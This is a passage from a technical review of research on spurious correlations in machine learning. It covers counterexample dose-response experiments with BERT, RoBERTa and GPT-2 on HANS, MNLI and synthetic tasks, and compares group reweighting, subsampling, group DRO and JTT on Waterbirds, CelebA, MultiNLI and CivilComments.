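| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |

All 100 models did about equally well on MNLI, so a researcher who tested only on that dataset would have had no reason to prefer one over another. McCoy, Min and Linzen think that many different solutions fit the training data about equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a model reaches. They used the same pretrained BERT weights for every model, and expect that repeating the pretraining might produce even more variation.

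A dose-response curve with one run per point is therefore unreliable. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, two runs on identical data will differ by about 14 points on average. The curve could rise or dip by that much without any change in the effect of the counterexamples. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take 16 runs at each dose.

The spread between runs also depends on the number of added examples. For non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, Rajič and colleagues report standard deviations of 3.4 points with no added examples, 24.3 with 100, and 5.3 with 1,000. With five runs, the average of 33% at 100 examples has a standard error of about 11 points. The five-class Colored MNIST network also varied most on the steep part of its curve, so researchers need the most repetitions there. In both cases, random differences between runs seem to matter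 most when the training data contain almost enough counterexamples.

The 100 runs also provide a baseline for the experiments with missing structures. When the added examples left out swapped subjects and objects, BERT still scored 100% on that structure, well above the best ordinary run. It also beat the best ordinary run on at least twelve of the fifteen non-entailed structures when each was left out, though sometimes by only a few points. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the transfer.

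### Longer training on the same exceptions

Rajič and colleagues normally kept the version of the model with the lowest loss on validation data. When they trained for longer without this step, BERT's overall accuracy on HANS rose from 52.2% to 64.8% without any added examples. That is higher than the 60.8% they got by adding 100 examples and stopping early. Accuracy on MNLI barely changed, and the validation data contained too few counterexamples to show that more training would help.

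According to Bhargava and colleagues, Tu and colleagues (2020) traced this effect to the few pairs in MNLI that resemble the non-entailed pairs in HANS. Models take longer to learn these pairs, and without them longer fine-tuning does not help. LaBonte and Muthukumar's model predicts this, because in it a small minority fraction delays learning of the core feature without preventing it. Memorization could also explain why models learn rare pairs late, but it would not explain better results on new pairs.

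### Negation in MultiNLI

Benchmarks for spurious correlations often use a different feature of MultiNLI, the presence of negation. Crowd workers tended to write contradictions by adding words such as "no" and "never", so negation is correlated with the contradiction label. The minority groups are the entailed and neutral pairs that contain a negation. When Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with ERM, its worst-group accuracy was 65.9% and its average accuracy was 82.8%. The gap is 17 points, compared with 23 on Waterbirds and 48 on CelebA in the same experiments.

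A model that labelled every pair with a negation as a contradiction would get 0% on the minority groups, so BERT uses much more than negation. Some of its mistakes may not involve the spurious feature. All 100 BERT models described above misclassified the same 526 of the 9,815 pairs in the MNLI development set, and some of those pairs arguably have the wrong label. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 pairs that a much larger model got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. Still, methods that give minority groups more weight raise worst-group accuracy on this benchmark, so unclear labels cannot explain the whole gap.

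Negation probably does less harm than a background because it is enough to classify fewer of the training examples. A model can classify nearly all of the Waterbirds training images by background alone, but in MultiNLI it still has to sort all the pairs without negation into three classes, which requires comparing the meanings of the two sentences. It can then use the same skill on pairs with a negation. If so, leaving the minority groups out of the training set should cause a far smaller drop than the 43 points on Waterbirds or the 25 points on CelebA.

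The word-overlap rule also applies to only a small part of MNLI, yet BERT fails almost completely on its counterexamples. The rest of the training data may explain the difference. Most pairs give a model practice in comparing meanings, but few require it to distinguish who did what to whom when all the words are the same. If this explanation is right, the minority fraction should matter most when only minority examples require the core feature. Worst-group accuracy on the negation benchmark would then respond only weakly to the minority fraction, so that benchmark would be a poor choice for measuring a dose-response curve.

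### Larger and newer models

The number of counterexamples a model needs also depends on its pretraining. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes on MNLI without any HANS examples, using two versions of the training code. RoBERTa is a later relative of BERT with more extensive pretraining.

| Model | Parameters | HANS accuracy, standard code | HANS accuracy, their own code |
|---|---|---|---|
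| BERT-tiny | 4 million | 50% | 50% |
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 51% | 52% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 54% | 69% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 72% | 78% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 73% | 78% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 80% | 82% |

All of these models had the same 261 counterexamples. The smaller ones learned nothing useful from them, while RoBERTa-large reached 82%, which would mean about 64% on non-entailed pairs if it got nearly all the entailed ones right. Parameter count is not the only factor, since ALBERT-base, which reuses the same weights in every layer, scored 67% and 69% with only 11 million parameters. The choice of training code changed BERT-base's score by 15 points, more than adding 100 HANS examples did in the experiments by Rajič and colleagues.

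Models with better scores may still rely partly on the shortcut. Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI training examples on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had low confidence and added random typos to 30% of the content words. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailed pairs and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions, whereas it should have changed by similar amounts for every label if the models had simply become less certain. The models may use the remaining word overlap when they cannot find better evidence. This would fit LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, in which a network learned the core feature but kept the spurious one.

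Newer language models can attempt the task from a prompt, without fine-tuning. Madaan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three Mistral models on HANS, MNLI and other inference datasets. Without examples in the prompt, all of them did poorly on both HANS and MNLI. A single example improved accuracy considerably, and the improvement levelled off at around ten examples. Larger models generally did better. Madaan and colleagues found almost no HANS text in the training data they checked, so memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the results.

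The newest of these models date from 2024, and stronger ones have appeared since. Their results are also hard to place on the same curve as BERT's. Examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights, and the Llama and Mistral models had not been fine-tuned on MNLI, the dataset from which BERT learned to rely on word overlap. A low score on a prompt without examples may mean only that the model misinterpreted the task. Reporting accuracy separately for entailed and non-entailed pairs would help distinguish misinterpretation from the use of a heuristic.

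## Text classification with controlled shares of counterexamples

The HANS experiments added counterexamples to a dataset that already contained some, so nobody knew their exact share. Researchers can set the share exactly by generating the whole training set from templates, so that every sentence fits both the intended rule and the shortcut, except for the counterexamples they choose to include. Two teams did this in 2020 and 2021, with shares as low as 0.1%.

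### From a million words of pretraining to 30 billion

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 classification tasks. Linguistic features, such as whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, depend on grammar. Surface features, such as whether a sentence contains "the", are visible in the string of words. In the task that combines these two examples, the form of the main verb always determines the label.

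| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" | Label | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes | 1 | Ordinary example |
| These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No | 0 | Ordinary example |
| These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | Yes | No | 1 | Counterexample |
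| These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. | No | Yes | 0 | Counterexample |

Warstadt and colleagues made 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences counterexamples (0, 10, 30 or 100 out of 10,000). They fine-tuned 13 RoBERTa models on each mixture for five passes through the data. They had pretrained 12 of the models themselves, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The other was the public RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words.

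The test sentences came from new templates, and the two features conflicted in every sentence. The score was the correlation between the model's predictions and the correct labels. It is 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic feature and −1 for one that always follows the surface feature.

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule overtakes the surface rule | Number in 10,000 |
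|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Switch still incomplete at 1% | – |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Switch already under way at 0% | – |

More pretraining therefore reduces the share of counterexamples needed, but slowly. Going from 10 million to 1 billion words lowers it by a factor of between 1 and 10. The tested shares are too far apart both to narrow this estimate and to tell whether the models switch suddenly, as the paper's term "phase transition" suggests, or just change quickly over a narrow range.

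The top and bottom rows differ from the others in more than the amount of text. The models trained on 1 million words had 45 million parameters instead of 125 million, and RoBERTa-base came from another team, which also trained it on news and web pages. The models trained on 10 million words or more were all the same size, so extra parameters cannot explain why those trained on more text needed a smaller share of counterexamples.

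The table also averages over very different pairs of features. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case. When title case competed with irregular past-tense verbs, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples to adopt the verb rule, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped using title case but never learned the verb rule, which shows that counterexamples can stop a model from using a shortcut without teaching it the intended rule.

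In separate control tasks, Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned each model to detect a single feature, with no other feature correlated with the label. Most models did almost perfectly on most features, even after little pretraining. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early but need far more text to learn to prefer them. RoBERTa-base sometimes showed this preference. In the tasks with "the", it usually followed the grammar even when "the" predicted every training label.

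### How easily a model can extract each feature

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether the share of counterexamples a model needs to rely on the core feature depends on how easily it can detect that feature compared with the spurious one. Their models had to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In one task, the core feature was whether a word such as "ever" fell within the scope of a negation, and the spurious feature was whether the sentence contained a negation at all.

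Lovering and colleagues built 20 classification tasks from three grammatical rules, with about 2,000 training sentences per task. In one example, the grammatical sentence "No student who was wrong ever resigned" contains a negation, while the ungrammatical "The student who was wrong ever resigned" does not. The counterexamples are ungrammatical sentences with a negation in the wrong place, such as "The student who was not wrong ever resigned". The researchers set the share of counterexamples at 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, which is 0 to about 1,000 sentences.

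To measure how extractable a feature is, they trained a classifier to detect it on successively larger blocks of data and added up its errors in predicting each new block. The total, in bits, is the feature's minimum description length (MDL). A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a low MDL. The comparison between the two features is

relative extractability = MDL(spurious feature) ÷ MDL(core feature)

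A relative extractability above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract than the spurious one. For each task, Lovering and colleagues found the lowest share of counterexamples at which a model became almost perfect (an F-score above 0.99). This share tended to be lower when relative extractability was higher. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. All four models eventually learned all 20 tasks. When the core feature was much easier to extract, they used it even without counterexamples.

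Lovering and colleagues found a more extreme contrast when they trained a small network from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the spurious feature. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the sequences were counterexamples. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the network still failed when counterexamples made up a large part of the data. The shares in the two experiments are hard to compare, because 0.1% is 200 examples here but only two in the grammar tasks.

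These results suggest that pretraining may make linguistic features easier to extract, which could explain what Warstadt and colleagues describe as a growing preference for those features. Passing a control task doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that a model can detect the feature after thousands of examples. The model may still take longer to detect it than to spot the word "the". Measuring MDL in their 12 models would help settle this. Lovering and colleagues caution that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

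The two designs also measure the dose differently. Warstadt and colleagues used counterexamples with both labels, so the correlation coefficient between feature and label is 1 − 2m, as in the balanced image datasets. In the grammar tasks, every counterexample is ungrammatical. If p is their share, the coefficient is

correlation coefficient = (1 − p) / (1 + p)

At 5%, both formulas give 0.90. At 50%, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.33. Even at 50%, a sentence without the spurious feature is always ungrammatical, so the feature still helps predict the label.

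### The same design with rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues repeated this design with reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews from their openings. The model earned reward for positive text when the prompt contained the core feature, and for negative text otherwise. A separate sentiment classifier scored the text. They trained the model on 24,576 prompts with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

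In one task, the core feature was a high rating at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review". In ordinary training prompts, both features were present ("8/10 review:") or both were absent ("3/10:"). Counterexamples had the word but a low rating ("3/10 review:"). The table shows the share of counterexamples at which the model earned a high reward on such prompts.

| Core feature | Spurious feature | Relative extractability | Share needed | Number of prompts |
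|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 0.65 | 1% | about 250 |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% | about 1,230 |
| Even number of spaces | Opening hyphen | 0.19 | 50% | about 12,300 |

The easiest core features needed no counterexamples. The pattern matches the supervised one, which is some of the most direct evidence that a dose-response relationship can carry over to reinforcement learning. However, the share of counterexamples needed differs fivefold between the first two tasks, even though their relative extractabilities are within about two standard deviations of each other, so something else must also affect the share needed.

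High reward on the counterexamples did not always mean that the model had learned the intended rule. Cruz and colleagues also tested prompts of a kind that never occurred in training, with the core feature but without the spurious one, such as "8/10:". In the rating task, reward on these prompts rose with the share of counterexamples. In most of the other tasks it did not rise consistently, perhaps because the model had learned a separate response to each kind of training prompt.

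In the task with spaces, a high share of counterexamples also made the model worse on ordinary prompts that had both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it learned to always write negative text, which is correct for three quarters of the prompts when 50% are counterexamples. Adding counterexamples that all have the same label can thus replace one shortcut with another, as it did with the passives in HANS.

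Reinforcement learning may also need a larger share of counterexamples. In Cruz and colleagues' experiment with number sequences, a transformer earned more than 0.9 of the maximum reward on the task with a 1 and a 2 when the share was 10%. The supervised network had needed only 0.1%. But the networks differed, and the transformer had to generate a rising or falling sequence instead of a single label.

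Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature. This is a reasonable check of competence, but it limits the results to successful training. The tasks are also closer to classification than to CoinRun, since each prompt fully determines which kind of text earns reward. The sentiment classifier stayed fixed, so the experiment does not test what happens when a reward model (a network trained on people's preferences between answers) learns a spurious correlation. For such a model, a counterexample might be a pair of answers in which people prefer the shorter one, when they usually prefer the longer one.

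### Fine-tuning experiments from 2025

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters to recall facts about individuals and to answer "I don't know" about people who were not in the training data, while varying the strength of a spurious correlation. Stronger correlations led to worse recall and fewer refusals, and larger models did no better. Together with the RoBERTa results, this suggests that more varied pretraining text may reduce the share of counterexamples needed even when more parameters alone do not, but the tasks are too different for a firm conclusion.

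*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares two shares of spurious data, 10% and 90%, in questions about documents, mathematics and instruction-following. For example, a model might learn to treat a spurious feature, such as a year in the answer, as a sign of correctness. Two shares this far apart can reveal an effect, but not how it changes between them. The 10% condition also does not necessarily contain 90% counterexamples, because an answer without the pattern need not contradict it.

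*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B-vision-instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on mixtures of ordinary examples and examples that involve a spurious correlation. It tested six shares of spurious-correlation examples, from 0% to 100%. The training and test sets contained different types of spurious correlation, so high accuracy required more than learning particular exceptions. As the share rose, both models did better on the new types but worse on ordinary examples. A higher share also meant more types of correlation in training, so the improvement may have come from the variety of these examples rather than their number.

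### CivilComments without its minority groups

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments, and the task is to recognise toxic ones. The spurious feature is whether a comment mentions an identity, such as a gender, religion or race. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with ERM on the full dataset and again without the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy fell from 55.6% to 8.4%, and average accuracy from 92.1% to 73.8%. Average accuracy fell much more than on Waterbirds or CelebA because of the group sizes.

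| Comments | Training examples | Share | Kept in the reduced dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 55% | Yes |
| Non-toxic, identity mentioned | 90,337 | 34% | No |
| Toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 5% | No |
| Toxic, identity mentioned | 17,784 | 7% | Yes |

Kirichenko and colleagues kept only toxic comments that mention an identity and non-toxic comments that do not. This removed 38% of the training data, compared with 5% for Waterbirds and 1% for CelebA. In the full dataset, only 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others, which gives a correlation coefficient of 0.13. Removing the counterexamples raised this weak correlation to a perfect 1, whereas removing 240 birds from Waterbirds strengthened a correlation that was already strong.

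The worst group may differ between the two runs, so the 47-point fall may compare accuracy on toxic comments with accuracy on non-toxic ones. The evaluation uses 16 overlapping groups, one for toxic and one for non-toxic comments about each of eight identities. A comment that mentions both a woman and a Muslim counts in two of them. With the full dataset, the worst group may well be one of the toxic groups, since only 11% of all comments are toxic. After the removal, it is almost certainly one of the non-toxic groups, because BERT had trained only on toxic comments about these identities.

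BERT did not rely on identity alone, even after the removal. A classifier that did would be right on 62% of comments in the original proportions, 12 points below BERT's average accuracy. If the test set has the same proportions, BERT must have correctly classified at least about a third of the test comments of the kinds that were removed.

Removing the minority groups had no effect on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy was 65.9% with them and 66.0% without them. The groups' small share of the training pairs (1.7%) does not explain this result, since removing the even smaller group of blond men greatly reduced worst-group accuracy on CelebA. BERT still had to compare meanings in the MultiNLI pairs without negation, whereas in the reduced CivilComments it could classify every training example by whether the comment mentioned an identity.

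### Counterexamples made by editing

A counterexample can also be a minimally edited copy of an ordinary example. Warstadt and colleagues' counterexamples are close to this, since replacing "the vase" with "some vase" removes the spurious feature but keeps the label. One can instead change the label and keep the spurious feature, for instance by rewriting a premise so that it no longer contradicts a hypothesis containing "never". Because the rest of the text stays the same, fewer other features could explain the change of label.

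Lovering and colleagues list Kaushik and colleagues (2020) among researchers who have had people help extend training sets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses a language model instead. The method finds the pairs of adjacent words most closely associated with a label in the training data. It then samples some examples containing each pair and has the language model edit their premises to change the correct label. Each word pair now occurs with two conflicting labels, which should bring the probability of each label to about 50%.

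That figure holds for the edited examples together with their originals, but not necessarily for the whole dataset. Suppose a word pair occurs in 200 contradictions and nowhere else. Editing 20 of them adds 20 counterexamples, which make up 9% of the resulting 220 examples. Reaching 50% would require editing all 200 or sampling the edited examples more often during training. The method's balanced sampling step, which is intended to limit forgetting, could also raise the effective share of counterexamples.

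Lovering and colleagues cite warnings by Kodner and Gupta (2020) and Jha and colleagues (2020) that augmented data can introduce new artifacts. For example, if a language model editing the examples often used the same phrase to reverse a label, that phrase would become a spurious feature. According to Warstadt and colleagues, Jha and colleagues also found it fairly easy to steer models away from shallow rules with added examples, but harder to steer them towards deeper ones.

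## Group reweighting, subsampling and group DRO

Ordinary training gives minority groups little influence because it weights every example equally. The simplest remedies weight groups equally or focus on whichever group has the highest loss. They need no new examples, but each training example must have a group label.

### The three objectives

Let p_g be the share of training examples in group g, and L_g the average loss in that group. ERM minimizes the sum of p_g × L_g over all groups. Group reweighting divides each example's loss by its group's share, which cancels the p_g:

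reweighted loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) / p_g = L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

Subsampling randomly discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one, then applies ERM to the rest. Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss:

group DRO loss = max over groups g of L_g

On Waterbirds, the first two methods work out as follows.

| Group | Share p_g | Reweighting factor 1/p_g | Images kept by subsampling |
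|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 73.0% | 1.4 | 56 of 3,498 |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 22.0% | 4.5 | 56 of 1,057 |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 3.8% | 26.1 | 56 of 184 |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 1.2% | 85.6 | 56 of 56 |

Under reweighting, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Reweighting and subsampling both raise the effective minority fraction from 5% to 50%. They also balance the two classes, so some of their benefit may come from correcting the shortage of waterbirds. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, waterbirds on land, which leaves only 224 images and discards more than half of the 240 minority images.

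### How group DRO updates its weights

The worst group can change from one training step to the next, which makes the maximum awkward to minimize directly. In their 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight q_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1. Each step of their algorithm does the following:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw an example from it.
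2. Compute the loss ℓ on that example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η × ℓ), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, scaling the adjustment by q_g.

Suppose η is 0.1, the weights start out equal, and the loss is 2 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on the other groups. After ten draws from each group, waterbirds on land have 69% of the weight and the other groups have about 10% each. The weights stop changing once all groups have the same loss. Regret-based level selection uses a similar idea, training agents on the levels where they fall furthest short of optimal performance.

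For convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. With such losses, some fixed set of group weights would give the same solution as group DRO, but finding it is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so suitable fixed weights may not exist for them. The paper gives an example with two data points where the worst-case loss is 0.6 under group DRO and 1.0 under every fixed weighting.

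Group DRO also has a weakness in large networks. Once a network fits all its training data, its loss is near zero in every group, so group DRO has little left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compared full training with strong weight decay and early stopping, which both prevent a perfect fit. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM → group DRO | CelebA, ERM → group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM → group DRO |
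|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0% → 76.9% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% → 84.6% | 37.8% → 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% → 86.0% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 66.0% → 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on MultiNLI and none on CelebA. With early stopping, it helped on all three. When a network cannot fit all the training examples, ERM does worst on the small groups, whereas group DRO spreads the errors more evenly across groups. For BERT on MultiNLI, early stopping helped but stronger weight decay did not.

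Even with strong weight decay, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

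### Does simple balancing suffice?

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, by Idrissi and colleagues, argues that reweighting or subsampling usually works about as well as more complicated methods. The table lists the paper's worst-group accuracies beside those of Sagawa and colleagues.

| Method | Experiments by | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
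| ERM | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Group reweighting | Sagawa and colleagues | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| ERM | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| Group reweighting | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% |
| Subsampling | Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% |

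The Waterbirds figures often quoted together, 91.4% for group DRO and 89.1% for subsampling, come from different experiments. When Idrissi and colleagues ran both methods, subsampling was two points ahead, well within the variation between runs. Among methods that use group labels in training, they found only one statistically significant difference on any benchmark, group DRO's advantage on MultiNLI. Subsampling was about seven times faster than group DRO per pass because it uses far fewer examples.

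The two sets of ERM results differ by 22 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA, far more than the results for the remedies do. Both teams chose their models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, but Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely. They tried 50 random combinations of settings per method, including batch size, which Sagawa and colleagues fixed at 128 for images. The best ERM setting on Waterbirds used batches of only four images and about 257 passes through the data. Careful tuning can therefore provide much of the benefit of balancing, and the 5% point on the Waterbirds dose-response curve depends heavily on how widely the experimenters searched for settings.

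The case for simple balancing does not hold on MultiNLI. Only 7% of its training pairs contain a negation, but balancing the six groups gives those pairs half the total weight. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is too drastic for a spurious feature that helps with so few examples. Sagawa and colleagues found that reweighting overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO adds weight only where the loss is high, so it can avoid upweighting a small group once the network classifies it well. The small effect of reweighting on MultiNLI is also consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that removing the minority groups made no difference on that dataset.

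### Why weights can stop mattering

The need for early stopping or strong weight decay has a mathematical explanation, which is clearest for linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss. Once an example has a large margin, its loss is roughly e^(−margin). Multiplying that loss by a weight c gives

c × e^(−margin) = e^(−(margin − ln c))

so a weight has the same effect as subtracting ln c from the margin. For a weight of 62, the subtraction is 4.1. If the classifier can separate the training data, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its parameters, which makes every margin grow without limit. A constant 4.1 matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 500. The classifier therefore tends towards the same max-margin solution with any positive weights, although it may approach it slowly.

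Discarding examples can change the max-margin solution. Suppose one class has examples at −3 and −1 on a line, and the other has examples at 2 and 5. The max-margin boundary lies halfway between the closest opposing examples, at 0.5. Giving the example at −3 a weight of 100 leaves the boundary at 0.5, but deleting the example at −1 moves it to −0.5.

In the memorization account, discarding majority examples also makes the core feature easier to use, because the model has fewer examples to memorize where that feature is misleading. Another explanation comes from *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022), which proves that balancing groups by discarding data can lower the worst-group error of max-margin classifiers when the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A large group then tends to contain more extreme examples than a small one,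 and a max-margin boundary depends on the extremes.

Experiments show a similar pattern in neural networks, which are not linear. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights clearly affected results early in training, but with enough training most ratios gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. Weight decay restored some of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explain why the effect fades once a model separates its training data. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached conclusions consistent with Byrd and Lipton's.

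### Model size on real images

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested the same prediction by varying model size. On CelebA, they trained 10-layer networks with widths from 1 to 96, using only weak weight decay.

| Training on CelebA | Worst-group test error | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, large network | over 50% | 4.6% |
| Reweighting, smallest network | 25.6% | 11.3% |
| Reweighting, large networks | over 60% | – |
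| Subsampling, large network | 15.1% | 11.1% |

The smallest reweighted network could not fit all the training data, so the weights still influenced which errors it made. The large ones fitted all the data and did no better than ERM on the worst group. Subsampling reversed the effect of size, so larger networks did better on the worst group. It used 5,548 of the 162,770 training images (3.4%) and gave the lowest worst-group error of all, but its average error was more than twice that of ERM.

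One experiment on Waterbirds varied the number of random features computed from a fixed pretrained network. With reweighting, a model with 90 features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit the training data had at least 42.4%. Strong weight decay greatly improved the large reweighted models on both Waterbirds and CelebA, but a small model was still the best on CelebA.

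The same method can therefore have a worst-group error of over 60% on CelebA in one paper and below 16% in another. The lower figure comes from Idrissi and colleagues, who chose the weight decay and stopping point separately for each method. When they allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy averaged over four benchmarks fell by 12 points for reweighting, 10.3 for group DRO and 1.5 for subsampling. On Waterbirds, their best reweighted model trained for three passes and their best subsampled model for about 175.

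Idrissi and colleagues also suggest that reweighting with early stopping works partly because it resembles subsampling. If training draws examples from each group equally often, it may stop before using all the majority examples. They calculate that their best reweighted model on CelebA used only 44% of the majority images. However, their formula gives that figure after about one pass, and they list about six passes for the best CelebA setting, which would use about 97%. The resemblance is closer on Waterbirds, where three passes would use about 64% of the landbirds on land.

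### Finding the minority without group labels

All three objectives require a group label for every training example. These labels are expensive to collect, and they cannot be collected if nobody knows what the spurious feature is. They do not have to be perfect, however. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Group DRO over the resulting 64 groups still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender.

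Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, infer the minority from a model's mistakes. Their method, JTT, first trains a network with ERM for a limited time and collects the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set. It then trains a second network with each example in the error set counted λ times:

JTT loss = λ × (total loss on the error set) + (total loss on all other examples)

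JTT raised worst-group accuracy over ERM from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, and from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI. Averaged over these three datasets and CivilComments, it closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO.

The error set only roughly matches the minority. On Waterbirds, it contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. From the proportions that Liu and colleagues report, the set had about 257 images, and over half of them were waterbirds on water, a majority group. Even a very large λ could therefore raise the effective minority fraction to only about 46%. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, which suggests that JTT works partly by giving more weight to the rarer class. Replacing each image with a random one from the same group left accuracy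 almost unchanged (86.0%).

If class balance accounts for much of the benefit, reweighting the classes should work about as well, and it requires no group labels in training. Idrissi and colleagues found that it did slightly better than JTT. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 76.2% over four benchmarks, compared with 74.1% for JTT and 73.5% for ERM. In their experiments, JTT improved substantially on ERM only on CivilComments.

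Methods that use a first network's mistakes to find the minority group also depend on when that network stops training. Liu and colleagues got good results on Waterbirds when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes over the data, and worse results with much shorter or longer training. *Out of Spuriousity* points out that a network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes too few mistakes to identify the minority. That paper instead groups images by their internal representations, then searches within the trained network for a smaller one that relies less on those groupings.

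### Group labels in tuning

Methods that train without group labels often still use them to choose settings. Liu and colleagues compared tuning for worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels on the validation data, with tuning for average accuracy, which does not. They also tested Learning from Failure, a two-network method like those in the Colored MNIST experiments, and CVaR DRO, which minimizes the average loss over whichever fixed fraction of examples has the highest losses.

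| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with → without group labels | CelebA, tuned with → without group labels |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% → 62.5% | 81.1% → 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% → 44.1% | 77.2% → 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% → 62.0% | 64.4% → 36.1% |

All three did worse when tuned without group labels than ERM did when tuned with them. ERM also depends on group labels in tuning. Idrissi and colleagues found that its average worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points when they tuned it for average accuracy, which requires no group labels. Subsampling, which uses group labels in training as well as tuning, scored only 5.3 points higher than ERM tuned with group labels. An "ERM" score in this literature may therefore already include most of the benefit of knowing the groups.

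Tuning needs far fewer labels than training does. JTT did as well on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images as with the full validation set, but its worst-group accuracy dropped to 76.0% with half that number. On CelebA, 993 images were enough.

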